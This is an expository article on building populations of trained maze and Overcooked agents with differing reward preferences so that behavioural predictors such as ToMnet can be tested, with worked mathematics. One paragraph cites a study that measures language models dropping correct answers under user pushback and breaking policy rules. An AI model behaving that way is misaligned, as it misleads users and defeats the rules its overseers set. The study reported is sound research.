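# Building populations of trained agents with different reward preferences to test behavioural prediction

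## The prediction task and why it needs many different agents

Behavioural prediction is the task of forecasting what an agent will do from a record of what it did before. An agent is a program that takes in information from an environment and picks actions that change it. An observer is a second program that watches the agent and forecasts its behaviour. In humans, psychologists call this ability theory of mind, the attribution of beliefs, desires and intentions to others, and computer scientists use the same name for the machine version. The field is loosely organised. Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, complains that researchers have proposed models without first defining the problem, and Mao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind*, found no standard set of tasks for comparing them. One version of the task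 is precisely defined, though, and a small example shows most of the definition.

In one example of the prediction task, an agent is in a maze, an 11 × 11 grid with a few walls and four coloured objects. The agent walks to the blue object and consumes it, which ends the episode (one run of the task from start to finish). An observer watches the whole walk, then sees a second maze with the walls and objects in new places and the same agent at its starting square. The observer must predict where the agent will go.

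Blue is a natural guess because the agent may prefer blue, but it may also take whatever is nearest, or it may never have seen the other three objects. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) gave this problem to a neural network called ToMnet. To include agents that favour nearby objects, they raised the penalty for each step from 0.01 to 0.5 for a fifth of one population, so that the penalty for a long detour outweighed the benefit. After seeing an agent make a single long walk to an orange object, ToMnet predicted that it would seek orange again from any starting square. After seeing a short walk to a green object that was the closest, ToMnet predicted that the agent would generally take something nearby.

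### What an agent consists of

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which programs improve by trial and error. A policy is the agent's rule for acting, which assigns a probability to each available action (here up, down, left, right and stay) based on what the agent observes. A reward function assigns a number to each outcome, such as 1 for consuming the blue object and a small penalty for every step. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much less a reward counts for each step it is delayed.

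An observation function maps the state of the environment to the input an agent receives. An agent has partial observability when that input omits part of the state. For instance, some of the agents that Rabinowitz and colleagues studied saw only a 5 × 5 window around their own square. A random seed is the number used to start the random-number generator in a training run. Two runs with the same reward but different seeds begin with different network weights and can end in different policies. Using ToMnet, Rabinowitz and colleagues found variety of this kind that nobody had designed. Among the agents with a limited view and no memory, some explored by following walls on the right-hand side and others on the left.

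In the usual formalism the reward and the observation function belong to the environment. Rabinowitz and colleagues took them out. Their environments are tuples (S, A, T): a set of states, a set of actions, and the probabilities with which actions lead from one state to another. Everything else travels with the agent, which is a tuple

(Ω, ω, R, γ, π)

where Ω is the set of inputs the agent can receive, ω its observation function, R its reward function, γ its discount factor and π its policy.

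Attaching the reward to the agent rather than the maze makes a population possible. If the reward belonged to the maze, an agent that earns its reward from blue and an agent that earns it from green would face two different environments, and an observer could attribute their different behaviour to the task. With the reward attached to the agent, researchers can place a hundred agents in the same maze, and any differences in where they go, beyond chance, come from the agents. Researchers can create different agents by varying the elements of the tuple. Changing R and training again gives an agent with another goal. Changing only ω can do this without new training, as when Rabinowitz and colleagues turned each trained network into four agents by permuting its object channels, the input layers that mark where each type of object lies. π need not be the best policy for R, so the population can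 also include agents that are clumsy, short-sighted or badly trained.

### What the observer does

ToMnet receives a handful of past episodes by one agent and must then answer a question about that agent in a current episode. It never receives the agent's reward function, policy or name. In the published experiments, its input included the entire grid, even the parts hidden from the agent, so it had to infer from behaviour alone how much the agent could see.

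Three networks are used to produce the forecasts. The character net processes the past episodes one at a time, turns each into a short list of numbers, and adds the lists up. The sum, called the character embedding, summarises the agent and had two or eight entries in most of the experiments. The mental-state net takes the current episode so far and the character embedding, and produces a second summary, of what the agent is currently doing. The prediction net takes both summaries and the current state of the maze and outputs the forecasts.

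It makes three of them. One is the next action, as a probability for each of the five moves. Another is the object consumed: for every object, the probability that the agent will have consumed it by the end of the episode. The last is the discounted future occupancy of squares, known as the successor representation, which says where the agent will spend its time, with nearer moments counting more. For an agent now at time t, the true value for a square s is

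SR(s) = (1/Z) · Σ γ^k · [agent is on s at time t + k]

where the sum runs over the remaining steps k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, the bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise, and Z scales the values so that they add up to 1. Take an agent that has three different squares left to occupy, and set γ to 0.5. The raw weights are 1, 0.5 and 0.25, and after division by 1.75 the squares get 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14. With γ at 0.99 all three get about a third. ToMnet predicted occupancy at γ = 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99, and so over short and long horizons at once.

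The prediction targets differ in how much they reveal about an agent's preference. In a corridor with one way out, an agent that prefers blue and an agent that prefers green take the same next step, so an observer can predict that step without knowing the agent's preference. The object the agent consumes at the end reveals its preference much more often.

Training pushes the observer to put high probability on what the agent then does. For the next action the penalty, or loss, is the negative log-likelihood:

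L = −log π̂(a)

Here a is the action the agent took and π̂(a) is the probability the observer had given it. If the agent steps left, the loss is −ln 0.7 = 0.36 for an observer that gave left a probability of 0.7, and 2.30 for one that gave it 0.1. An observer that gives all five actions equal probability always has a loss of ln 5 = 1.61, which is a useful baseline for uninformed guessing. Even a perfect observer usually can't reach zero, because policies can be random. If an agent goes left or up with equal chance, the lowest possible average loss is ln 2 = 0.69. The complete ToMnet averaged 0.73 on trained agents that were new to it, which is equivalent to giving the true action a probability of about 0.48 each time.

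Mao and colleagues report a criticism by the cognitive scientist Julian Jara-Ettinger that ToMnet needed 32 million samples to infer goals about as well as a six-month-old infant, who would have to see 175,000 labelled demonstrations a day to receive that many. The figure matches the training schedule of 2 million batches of 16. Each sample is a question about an agent. In the experiment with trained neural networks, the same number of questions concerned only 120 agents, and agents are scarcer than questions in a test of prediction.

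### Why one agent is not enough

Suppose researchers train and test an observer on a single agent that prefers blue. The observer can predict the consumed object correctly every time, or nearly so, by always answering "blue" and ignoring the past episodes. Adding more mazes does not solve this problem, since "blue" stays correct in each of them. If the researchers add an agent that prefers green, the right answer depends on which agent the observer has been watching.

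A predictor can also score well by using only what all the agents have in common. Without any past episodes, ToMnet predicted the next action better than chance, because every agent in that population moved away from corners and took an object if it was the only one within reach. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) measured the same effect in language models, running twelve model configurations through nine behavioural tests, one of which counts how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user pushes back. The average behaviour of the other models predicted a given model's pattern with a mean correlation of 0.53. The paper also estimated how much of the reliably measurable variation was specific to the individual model. The estimates ranged from about 0.04 on a capability test to about 0.97 on tests of whether agents break policy rules. With only one model, researchers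 could not make this estimate, or tell whether a predictor was using information specific to that model or only how such models behave in general.

The training population matters too, because the observer learns its expectations from it. Rabinowitz and colleagues showed this with agents simple enough that the correct predictions can be calculated by hand. Each agent had fixed probabilities for the five actions and ignored the maze. In one species (a group of agents that share a construction), nearly every agent repeated a single action, while in another the probabilities were far more even. Each agent's probabilities were drawn from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of generating random sets of probabilities, with its parameter α set to 0.01 for the repetitive species and 3 for the even one. If an unfamiliar agent steps left once, the probability that its next step is also to the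 left is, by Bayes' rule, (α + 1)/(5α + 1), which is 0.96 in the repetitive species and 0.25 in the even one. ToMnet came close to the Bayesian answer for the species it had trained on, did worse on agents from another species, and adapted to both after training on a mixture.

*Divergent Paths* (2026) provides more recent evidence for this. It describes a system that learns to predict the outcome of language-model agents' runs. When its training data came from a single model, the system scored 0.795 on runs from a model not in that data (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Training on two models raised the score to 0.835, compared with roughly 0.86 on models it had trained on. All the models worked on the same tasks, so the second model added different behaviour but no new tasks.

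### New situations and new agents

A test can hold out either mazes or agents, and the two support different claims. If the observer has trained on an agent's behaviour in some mazes and then predicts that agent's behaviour in others, success shows that it can apply what it learned about a familiar agent to a new situation. It may do this by storing a separate profile for each training agent. If researchers instead hold out whole agents, a stored profile is of no direct use, and the observer has to infer how each new agent behaves from the few episodes it is given.

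Much published work tests prediction on agents the predictor has already seen. In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026), a forecaster trained on one language model's behaviour predicted how that model would behave on a category of questions left out of training. This tests prediction in new situations, but not prediction of other models. In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025) wrote ten small rule-based agents for a grid world, recorded 100 trajectories from each, and set aside 100 of the 1,000 for evaluation. They split the data by trajectory, so the same agent could appear in both training and evaluation.

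Rabinowitz and colleagues trained the observer on 120 agents and tested it on another 120 from training runs with different seeds. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) applied the same design to bargaining and negotiation between language models in *Predicting Decisions of AI Agents from Limited Interaction through Text-Tabular Modeling*. They trained their predictor on 13 agents and tested it on 91 others, which were versions of programs that 34 student teams had entered in a competition. For each test agent, the predictor received a few complete past games, up to 16 in the main results, and predicted whether the agent would accept the current offer and what it would propose next.

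Few studies report both tests side by side. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) does so with simulated pedestrians who choose among 24 destinations. The observer trained on 15 agents. Given the full path, it identified the right destination in 55.56% of new episodes by those agents and 56.88% of episodes by new agents. Halfway along the path, the figures were 36.32% and 36.11%. The observer thus appeared to predict new agents about as well as familiar ones. However, the new agents seem to have been easier to predict, since two comparison methods scored higher on them at the halfway point. A Bayesian method that knows how the pedestrians choose their routes, but had no training on these agents, went from 34.8% to 40.4%. Counting an agent's past visits went from 12.3% to 15.4%. The observer's similar scores may therefore hide a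 small loss of accuracy on new agents.

Success on new agents also does not imply success in new situations. The system in *Divergent Paths* performed fairly well on an unfamiliar model, but on an unfamiliar benchmark it did no better than an untrained version of itself, regardless of how many benchmarks it had trained on.

### Trained reward and measured preference

So far, "an agent that prefers blue" has referred to both the agent's trained reward and its measured preference. The trained reward is the reward function used to train the agent, which researchers know because they wrote it. The measured preference is what researchers observe the agent choosing when it has alternatives. The two hardly differ for agents that compute the best plan for their reward, as in the opening example, but for a trained network researchers have to test how closely they match.

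In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) define an agent's preferences by its behaviour in mazes containing two objects. They ran 100 episodes for each possible pair and recorded how often the agent reached each object first and how often it reached neither within 200 steps. Agents trained on one object and then another still valued features of the first, although the later reward did not encourage this.

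A single choice does not reliably show which object an agent prefers. An agent shut in a chamber with only the blue object will often consume it whatever its reward, because that ends the episode and stops the step penalties. An agent can also have a preference that its behaviour does not reveal. Rabinowitz and colleagues trained some agents that could not see the maze. Each had a preferred object in its reward function but could not show that preference in its behaviour, so ToMnet's summary of a blind agent contained no information about which object it preferred.

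ToMnet's loss compares its forecast with what the agent did, so the prediction score remains valid even if the agent's preferences differ from the reward it was trained on. But such a difference undermines the further claim that the observer has worked out what the agent was trained to pursue. Researchers make that claim whenever they group agents by trained reward and check whether the observer's summaries fall into the same groups.

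## Sampling reward functions and selecting agents that differ

The most direct way to get agents with different preferences is to draw a reward function at random for each one and then find a policy for it. For a small maze, a program can compute the best policy exactly. For larger environments, researchers train a neural network on the reward and use whatever policy results. Either way, they can easily add more reward functions, but the number of reward functions does not reliably show how many different agents a population contains.

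### Planning agents with random rewards

Rabinowitz and colleagues computed exact policies for the simplest goal-directed agents in their experiments. Each maze held four objects, and the researchers drew each agent's rewards for them from a Dirichlet distribution with α = 0.01, so the four rewards added up to 1. The agent received a penalty of 0.01 for each move and 0.05 for each collision with a wall. The episode ended after 31 steps if the agent had not consumed an object.

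The agents planned by value iteration. This algorithm gives every square s a value V(s) and repeatedly applies the update

V(s) ← max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ V(s′) ]

where s′ is the square to which action a leads and γ is 1. It stops when the values no longer change. If an object worth 1 lies at the end of a corridor, the square next to it gets a value of 0.99, the one before that 0.98, and so on back along the corridor. The agent then always moves to the neighbouring square with the highest value and picks at random between equal ones. There is no training run and therefore no random seed, so two planning agents with the same rewards are the same agent.

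The value of α largely determines how many kinds of preference the population has. One measure of how far an agent's reward is concentrated on a single object is the sum of the squared rewards, Σr². It is 1 if one object has all the reward and 0.25 if the four have equal shares. For a Dirichlet distribution over four objects, each squared reward has the average value

E[r²] = α(α + 1) / (4α(4α + 1))

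and adding up the four gives

E[Σr²] = (α + 1) / (4α + 1)

With α = 0.01 this is 1.01/1.04, or about 0.97. Because the rewards add up to 1, Σr² is at most the largest reward, so an agent's favourite object accounts for at least 97% of the total reward on average. With α = 1, which makes every division of the reward equally likely, E[Σr²] is only 0.4.

Move penalties add up to at most 0.31 over an episode. If an agent's favourite object is worth at least 0.31 more than any other, the agent will walk to it whenever it can get there in time. With α = 0.01, only about one agent in fifty has a smaller margin. Nearly all the others belong to one of four groups, one for each object, and the agents within a group behave alike as long as their favourite is within reach. Drawing ten thousand agents instead of a hundred therefore produces thousands of new reward vectors but still only about four kinds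 of preference. There would be 24 kinds if the full ranking of the four objects affected behaviour. An agent held out from this population has rewards that did not appear in the observer's training, but the observer has very probably trained on agents that behave the same way.

In one experiment, a fifth of the agents lost 0.5 reward per move. They added roughly one more kind to the population, because such an agent chooses a worthless object over a favourite worth 1 when it is more than two steps closer.

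### Different rewards, same behaviour

Reward functions that look very different can produce agents that behave identically. The simplest case is multiplying the whole reward function by a positive number. Suppose blue is worth 1 and is 15 steps away, green is worth 0.9 and is 3 steps away, and each move carries a penalty of 0.01. The agent would get a total of 0.85 from blue and 0.87 from green, so it takes green. If the values and the penalty are all ten times larger, the totals are 8.5 and 8.7, and it still takes green. The penalty has to grow too, because if it stays at 0.01 while the objects become ten times more valuable, the totals are 9.85 for blue and 8.97 for green, and the agent switches to blue.

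For trained networks the equivalence is only approximate. Rabinowitz and colleagues trained their neural agents with a bonus for randomness, weighted at 0.005, to encourage exploration. Multiplying the rewards by ten without changing this bonus would make the bonus matter less, and the resulting agents would probably act more predictably.

Another case is potential-based shaping, which rewards an agent for progress without changing which policy is best. The designer gives every state a number Φ, called its potential, and adds a bonus of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the agent's reward for moving from s to s′. When γ is 1, the bonuses along a walk sum to Φ(end) − Φ(start), because the terms in between cancel. If Φ is also 0 wherever an episode ends, every complete walk from a given starting square gets the same total bonus, so the bonus can't favour one walk over another.

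Suppose, for example, that an agent starts six steps from blue, gains 0.1 for each step towards it and loses 0.1 for each step away. Every route to blue, however indirect, gives a total bonus of 0.6. If green is four steps from blue, a walk to green gives a bonus of only 0.2, so the agent must receive another 0.4 on the final step for the shaping to be neutral. If the designer forgets to add this, blue becomes worth 0.4 more relative to green, and the trained agent may have a different preference.

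A high move cost can also make different rewards look the same in some mazes. Suppose each move costs 0.5, and orange is two steps away, blue six and green seven. An agent that gets 1 only for blue would net −2 from blue and −1 from orange, so it takes orange. An agent that gets 1 only for green would net −2.5 from green, so it takes orange too. If blue were three steps away, the first agent would go to blue and the second would still take orange. A test that includes such mazes can tell these two agents apart, but no maze can separate planning agents whose rewards differ only by scaling or neutral shaping.

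A reward written to produce a particular behaviour can also fail to produce it. In *PopGen*, Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026) had a language model describe different ways of playing a cooperative cooking game, such as specialising in taking onions to the pot. They turned each description into two agents, one controlled by a program the language model wrote and the other a neural network trained on a reward function it wrote. A model that can read images then judged whether each agent's play matched the description. It accepted 66% of the programs' runs and 43% of the trained networks' runs. In a foraging game where two agents must time their actions together, the figures were 61% and 13%. The comparison may favour the programs, because PopGen revises them until they reach a target on this same score, but the trained networks still failed to show the intended behaviour in most of their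 runs in both games.

PopGen also tested how a lack of variety among training partners affects an agent's performance. Teiletche and colleagues trained agents to cooperate in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks make and serve soup together. Each agent trained with a pool of eight partners, of which between one and eight were distinct and the rest were copies. With one or two distinct partners, every trained agent scored around zero with at least one of the test partners. With three or more, the average score with the worst test partner rose to as high as 39. Average scores improved little beyond four distinct partners.

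### Generating partners in ZSC-Eval

Researchers can avoid relying on the list of rewards by training more agents than they need, recording how they behave, and keeping a set of agents that behave differently from one another. *ZSC-Eval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a toolkit that does this for zero-shot coordination, the problem of cooperating with partners an agent has never trained with. The score is the reward the team earns, and no observer makes forecasts. However, the result depends on which agents are in the test population, as it does when testing predictions about unfamiliar agents. Most of the experiments used Overcooked. Below, "cooperator" means the agent under test and "partner" means a member of the test population.

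The toolkit generates partners from a family of reward functions:

r_w(s, a) = r(s, a) + φ(s, a) · w

Here r is the game's ordinary reward, and φ has an entry for each event that marks whether it has just happened. The vector w gives each event a weight, which determines what a partner likes or dislikes doing. Each weight must be between −20 and 20, and at most three can be nonzero, which rules out very strange behaviour. Keeping r in the formula discourages partners from sabotaging the team.

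In Overcooked, the weight for taking a dish from the dispenser can be −20, 0 or 10, and the weight for putting an ingredient in a pot can be −20, 0, 3 or 10. A partner with −20 for dishes and 10 for ingredients should fill the pots and leave the dishes to the other cook. Only six events can have nonzero weights, and at most three can have them at once, which allows 274 combinations of the listed values. Including the weight for completed orders, which can be 0.1 or 1, would double this number. The family is small and contains only preferences about events that the designers listed.

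For each sampled w, the toolkit trains two networks together. One plays the partner and receives r_w, while the other receives the ordinary reward r and learns to work with it. Both learn by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits how much the policy changes in each update. Training aims for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies in which neither player can do better by changing its own policy alone. The second network is then approximately the best response to the partner, the policy that earns the most when playing with it. Wang and colleagues discarded partners that could not complete a single delivery with their best response. They generated up to 194 candidates for a kitchen layout.

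The toolkit then selects up to 30 partners by comparing the best responses. Suppose one partner prefers carrying onions and another avoids touching dishes. They have different rewards and behave differently, but a cooperator may succeed with both by handling the dishes, so including both adds little to the test. A partner that only handles dishes requires the cooperator to fetch onions, which is a different skill.

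Wang and colleagues compared the two ways of selecting partners, using 176 candidates from one layout and sets of 2 to 15 partners. Selecting by best responses gave sets with more varied best responses than selecting by the partners' own behaviour. This is largely expected, because the comparison used the same quantity that the selection had maximised. Their event counts provide more independent evidence. Partners selected by best responses made more use of the kitchen counters, where cooks pass things to each other.

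In a prediction test, the observer forecasts what the agent does, so the agents' own behaviour is the right thing to compare. Two agents can behave differently even when they require the same response from a teammate.

### When two agents count as different

To select a varied set, the toolkit measures how much its members differ. It describes each best response by a vector θ of the average number of times each event happens in an episode. It then builds a similarity matrix K, in which the entry for candidates i and j is the dot product θᵢ · θⱼ. The diversity of a set is the determinant of the submatrix of K containing only its members' rows and columns.

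The two-agent case shows how this works. If both vectors have length 1 and c is the cosine of the angle between them, K has ones on its diagonal and c in the other two places, so

det K = 1 · 1 − c · c = 1 − c²

The diversity of two agents falls from 1 when they have no events in common (c = 0) to 0 when they are identical (c = 1). At c = 0.9 it is 0.19.

For larger sets, the determinant is the squared volume of the shape that the vectors span. It is zero whenever one agent's vector is a weighted sum of the others', even if no two agents are alike. It is also zero for any set with more agents than events, so it can't rank large populations described by a short list of events. Wang and colleagues saw diversity rise and then fall as sets grew, and suggested linearly dependent partners as the cause. They considered comparisons meaningful only between sets of the same size.

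The formula 1 − c² holds only for vectors of length 1, but the toolkit's definition uses raw event counts. The determinant for two agents is then 1 − c² multiplied by both squared lengths, which favours agents with high event counts. For example, two agents with counts (3, 4) and (4, 3) are very similar (c = 0.96) but have a determinant of 49, while two agents with counts (1, 0) and (0, 1) share no events and have a determinant of only 1. Dividing each vector by its length would change the determinants to 0.08 and 1, ranking the dissimilar pair higher.

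The choice of features matters even more. Suppose two agents always end up at the blue object, one by following walls on its left and the other by following walls on its right. Their diversity is zero if the features count consumed objects, because both agents then have the vector (10, 0, 0, 0). If the features instead count left and right turns, and the agents have the vectors (9, 1) and (1, 9), then c is 0.22 and the diversity is 0.95 after scaling the vectors to length 1. A test of which object an agent will consume needs only one of these agents, but a test of the next action needs both.

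Teiletche and colleagues object to measuring diversity from trajectories for a similar reason. Two cooks can take different paths through the kitchen even if both only carry onions. PopGen instead converts the written description of each agent into a vector and averages the distances between the vectors. This average measures how different the agents were meant to be. A third of the runs didn't match their descriptions even when the agents were programs, so the agents' behaviour could vary less than the descriptions do, or in ways the descriptions don't cover.

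With 194 candidates there are more than 10¹⁶ sets of ten, too many to check one by one. The toolkit instead draws many random sets using a determinantal point process, which selects each set with probability proportional to its determinant, and keeps the set with the largest determinant. It then adds earlier versions of the selected partners, saved during training when they scored about half as well, so that the test includes less skilled partners.

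The scoring also accounts for differences in skill. A low team score is weak evidence of a poor cooperator if the partner is so clumsy that even the best response to it earns little. Wang and colleagues therefore divide the team's score by what the best response earns with the same partner, then average the middle half of these ratios. The corresponding correction for prediction would be to subtract each agent's lowest possible loss from the predictor's loss, because that minimum is higher for agents that act more randomly.

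### Comparison with human players

Wang and colleagues compared their test population with human partners. They recruited 152 participants and kept valid data from 145, each of whom played with seven cooperators in two Overcooked layouts, in rounds of about a minute. They ranked five training methods by how well the resulting cooperators did with people. They then compared this ranking with those obtained when the partners were their test population, networks that imitate recorded human play, or agents trained by self-play, which learn by playing with copies of themselves.

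| Test partners | Agreement with human ranking, Coordination Ring | Agreement with human ranking, Counter Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| ZSC-Eval partners | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Imitators of human play | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Self-play agents | 0.70 | 0.10 |

Agreement here is Spearman's rank correlation between two rankings, which is 1 if they are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. With five methods, 0.90 means two neighbours in the ranking have swapped places. A random order would agree at least this well about 4% of the time. All the rankings put self-play last, which makes some agreement easy to reach. The results favour the ZSC-Eval partners, but they come from two layouts, and the imitators did just as well in one of them.

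These checks concern how a population ranks the cooperators available by 2024. A population that ranks cooperators correctly may not be good for testing prediction.

### Training and test partners from the same method

Wang and colleagues argue that a test is weaker if the same method produces both the training partners and the test partners, because the two groups are then likely to behave alike even if they share no agents. They found this similarity in populations from a training method that rewards the group for varied actions. Populations trained with different random seeds, settings and network architectures still learned similar behaviour, so a cooperator trained with one population has already encountered much of the behaviour in another.

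Hidden-utility self-play, one of the methods ZSC-Eval ranks, builds its training partners much as the toolkit builds its test partners, by rewarding them for events. It came first in 48% of the toolkit's rankings, which cover nine layouts and three population sizes, while the next method came first in 30%. In Coordination Ring, the toolkit ranked it second and people ranked it third. The method may simply be good, since it also came first with people in Counter Circuit, but we can't tell from these rankings how much it gained from practising with partners similar to the test partners.

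*Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games* (2025) rejects the common test of pairing agents trained with the same algorithm but different seeds, because they may share implicit knowledge about each other. It adds 40 partners from four other training methods. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) reports results separately for partners from the same method and partners from other methods, so any loss with the second group is visible.

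Other researchers still use a single method to construct partners. In *CooT*, Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on the play of partners with hidden event-based rewards and tested it on partners from the same initial pool. Success in that test shows that the model can adapt to new partners of a familiar kind. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) also tests with partners that prefer certain events, choosing 12 from 24 candidates per layout in one game and 12 from 60 in another.

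Hand-written agents separate test partners from training partners more clearly. Teiletche and colleagues wrote their test partners in advance without a language model and never showed them to the models that generated the training partners. *ConventionPlay* (2026) uses three test populations: one covers the known conventions of each game, one is a sample of agents that respond to those conventions with limited abilities, and one consists of hand-written agents. In a repeated game, for instance, one hand-written agent copies its partner's action only if the action belongs to a fixed set. Hand-written agents take more work, however, and can only use strategies that somebody thought of.

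Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026), in *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, measured how much the method of constructing partners matters. In their game, one player controls a lunar lander's main engine and the other its side thrusters. They trained cooperators with four kinds of partner, then tested each cooperator with partners of the same kind and of the other three kinds. The test partners were all new, except for one partner that each cooperator of one kind had trained alongside, so the comparison mostly isolates the change in construction method.

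Cooperators trained by a version of population-based training, in which each agent learns with the others in a population, scored 277.9 with new partners of their own kind and 242.9 with the other kinds, a loss of about 13%. Those trained by fictitious co-play, with partners taken from several stages of self-play, dropped from 280.1 to 232.6, a loss of about 17%. Chance would not readily explain either loss, but it could explain the 19.9 points lost by a third method. If prediction behaves similarly, an observer's score on held-out agents built in a familiar way will overstate how well it predicts agents built in another way.

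The fourth kind of cooperator improved from 203.4 to 266.6. Simmons and colleagues had trained it with partners whose slow reactions and limited perception were modelled on human limits. They take the fact that it did not get worse as a sign that these cooperators do not depend on how their partners were generated. But they caution that the size of the change can't be compared directly with the others, because the slow-reacting partners were the hardest for every cooperator and a low starting score is easier to improve. When neither cooperator in a comparison had trained with the kind of partner being tested, these cooperators did about as well as those from population-based training and fictitious co-play.

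The slow-reacting partners also differ in ways that do not come from rewards. Simmons and colleagues chose not to vary the rewards because a designer's choice of rewards can push agents into artificial roles. All their partners pursued the same objective but differed in reaction time and in how large a change in speed or tilt had to be before they registered it. Every cooperator's scores had a standard deviation above 100 points across the fifteen test partners of this kind, compared with between 7 and 29 for the other three kinds. Some of that spread may reflect differences in skill, since a slower partner is harder to fly with.

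## Permuting what a trained agent sees

Changing what a trained agent sees can change which object it appears to prefer, without further training. Rabinowitz and colleagues used this to get four agents from each neural network in their population.

### Building ToMnet's population

The networks acted in 11 × 11 mazes with up to six walls and five objects. Consuming any of four objects ended the episode, while consuming the fifth, called the subgoal, did not. An agent received a reward of 1 for consuming the subgoal and 1 for consuming its preferred object, for instance the blue one. To collect both rewards, it had to consume the subgoal first. The other three objects gave no reward. Each move reduced the reward by 0.005 and each collision with a wall by 0.05, and episodes lasted at most 51 steps.

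A network's input consisted of nine 11 × 11 grids. Four marked empty squares, walls, the agent and the squares outside its view, and the other five each marked the location of one object. To make a permuted copy, Rabinowitz and colleagues reordered the grids for the four objects that end the episode before passing them to the trained network. In their example, they swapped the first and third object grids of a network that preferred blue. A pink object in the top-left corner then appeared in the grid that had always shown blue, so the network walked to that corner. Its weights had not changed, but it now acted like an agent that preferred pink. ToMnet saw the real maze, so it saw the agent walk to the pink object.

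Besides the random seed, the researchers varied the field of view (none, 3 × 3, 5 × 5, 7 × 7 or 9 × 9), the architecture (with or without memory) and the depth (two or four convolutional layers). In each of the 5 × 2 × 2 = 20 conditions, they trained 33 networks and kept the 20 with the highest average return (total reward in an episode). They randomly assigned ten of these to train the observer and ten to test it, and the permutations then quadrupled both groups.

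| Stage | Per condition | All 20 conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Networks trained | 33 | 660 |
| Networks kept | 20 | 400 |
| Networks for training and test | 10 and 10 | 200 and 200 |
| Agents after permutation | 40 and 40 | 800 and 800 |

Each experiment used only some of the conditions. In the main experiment, ToMnet trained on 120 agents that came from 30 networks, ten for each of three species, and the 120 test agents came from 30 other networks. Rabinowitz and colleagues split the networks before copying them, so no network had copies in both sets, but the four copies of each network are still not independent of each other.

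Training separately for each of the four objects would have taken 2,640 runs instead of 660, and each run lasted more than 100 million steps.

### Why a copy performs as well as its original

Let σ be a relabelling of the four objects, such as the one that exchanges blue and pink. For any state s of the maze, σs is the same state with the labels exchanged. The walls, the agent and the subgoal stay where they are, but blue now stands where pink stood and pink where blue stood. If π is the trained policy, the permuted copy is the policy

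π_σ(a | s) = π(a | σs)

In maze s, the copy does what the original would do in maze σs. The reward function that goes with it is

R_σ(s, a) = R(σs, a)

If R gives a reward of 1 for blue, R_σ gives a reward of 1 for pink. The copy's expected return under R_σ equals the original's under R, provided that relabelling changes neither the maze's transition probabilities nor its starting-state probabilities. That is, T(σs′ | σs, a) = T(s′ | s, a), where T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and b(σs) = b(s), where b(s) is the probability that an episode begins in s.

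To see why, take any path s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on. The copy follows it with probability

b(s₀) · π(a₀ | σs₀) · T(s₁ | s₀, a₀) · π(a₁ | σs₁) · …

The conditions allow us to replace b(s₀) with b(σs₀) and T(s₁ | s₀, a₀) with T(σs₁ | σs₀, a₀), and likewise for every later step. The product becomes

b(σs₀) · π(a₀ | σs₀) · T(σs₁ | σs₀, a₀) · π(a₁ | σs₁) · …

which is the probability that the original follows the relabelled path σs₀, a₀, σs₁, a₁ and so on. The two paths also earn the same, because at each step the copy receives R_σ(s, a) and the original receives R(σs, a), and these are equal by definition. Every path has exactly one relabelled counterpart. Multiplying each path's probability by its return and adding up over all paths therefore gives the same total for both policies.

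The argument holds even if π is a poor policy, such as that of a barely trained network, and the copy inherits the original's mistakes along with its skill. Rabinowitz and colleagues describe their agents as competent but not optimal, and those with larger fields of view were often slow to react when objects changed places. In one case, the blue object suddenly appeared directly above an agent that preferred it. The agent became only slightly more likely to move up on that step, and reliably turned back one step later. Its pink-preferring copy would be just as slow to react to the pink object.

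Because the returns are equal, it also makes no difference whether researchers select the best networks before or after copying them, apart from chance variation in the measured returns. Either way, selection removes the weakest 13 of every 33 networks, so the population is more competent than a typical set of training runs.

For an agent with a limited view or a memory, σ has to apply to everything the network has received so far in the episode. This works if the observation function treats all objects alike, as it does here, because the agent's window hides squares by position, regardless of what is on them. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) prove the general result in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, which studies teammates who must cooperate without having agreed on names for the things in their game. If the transitions, observations, rewards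 and starting probabilities of two problems all match after relabelling, any policy for one translates into a policy for the other with the same expected return. Their version covers several agents and allows actions to be relabelled too. The ToMnet copies don't need to relabel actions, because "up" and "left" mean the same thing whatever the objects are called.

In ToMnet's mazes, when an agent stepped on the subgoal, there was a 10% chance that the other four objects would instantly trade places at random. This preserves the symmetry because every rearrangement was equally likely, so relabelling the objects changes none of the probabilities. If only blue and green could trade places, swapping the labels blue and pink would change the probabilities and break the symmetry.

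### A corridor with two objects

A small example shows what the result does and does not imply about a single maze. An agent starts on the third square of a four-square corridor. One object is on the first square, two steps to the left, and another is on the fourth, one step to the right. There is no subgoal, each move carries a penalty of 0.005, and the agent never turns around after its first move.

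Suppose a network trained to reach blue goes to it with probability 0.9 when blue is next to it. When blue is two steps away and pink is next to it, the network goes to blue with probability 0.6 and otherwise takes pink, so its expected return is 0.6 × 0.99 − 0.4 × 0.005 = 0.592. We then swap the blue and pink channels.

| Maze | Original, rewarded for blue | Copy, rewarded for pink |
|---|---|---|
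| Blue on the left, pink on the right | Goes left with probability 0.6, earns 0.592 | Goes right with probability 0.9, earns 0.8945 |
| Pink on the left, blue on the right | Goes right with probability 0.9, earns 0.8945 | Goes left with probability 0.6, earns 0.592 |

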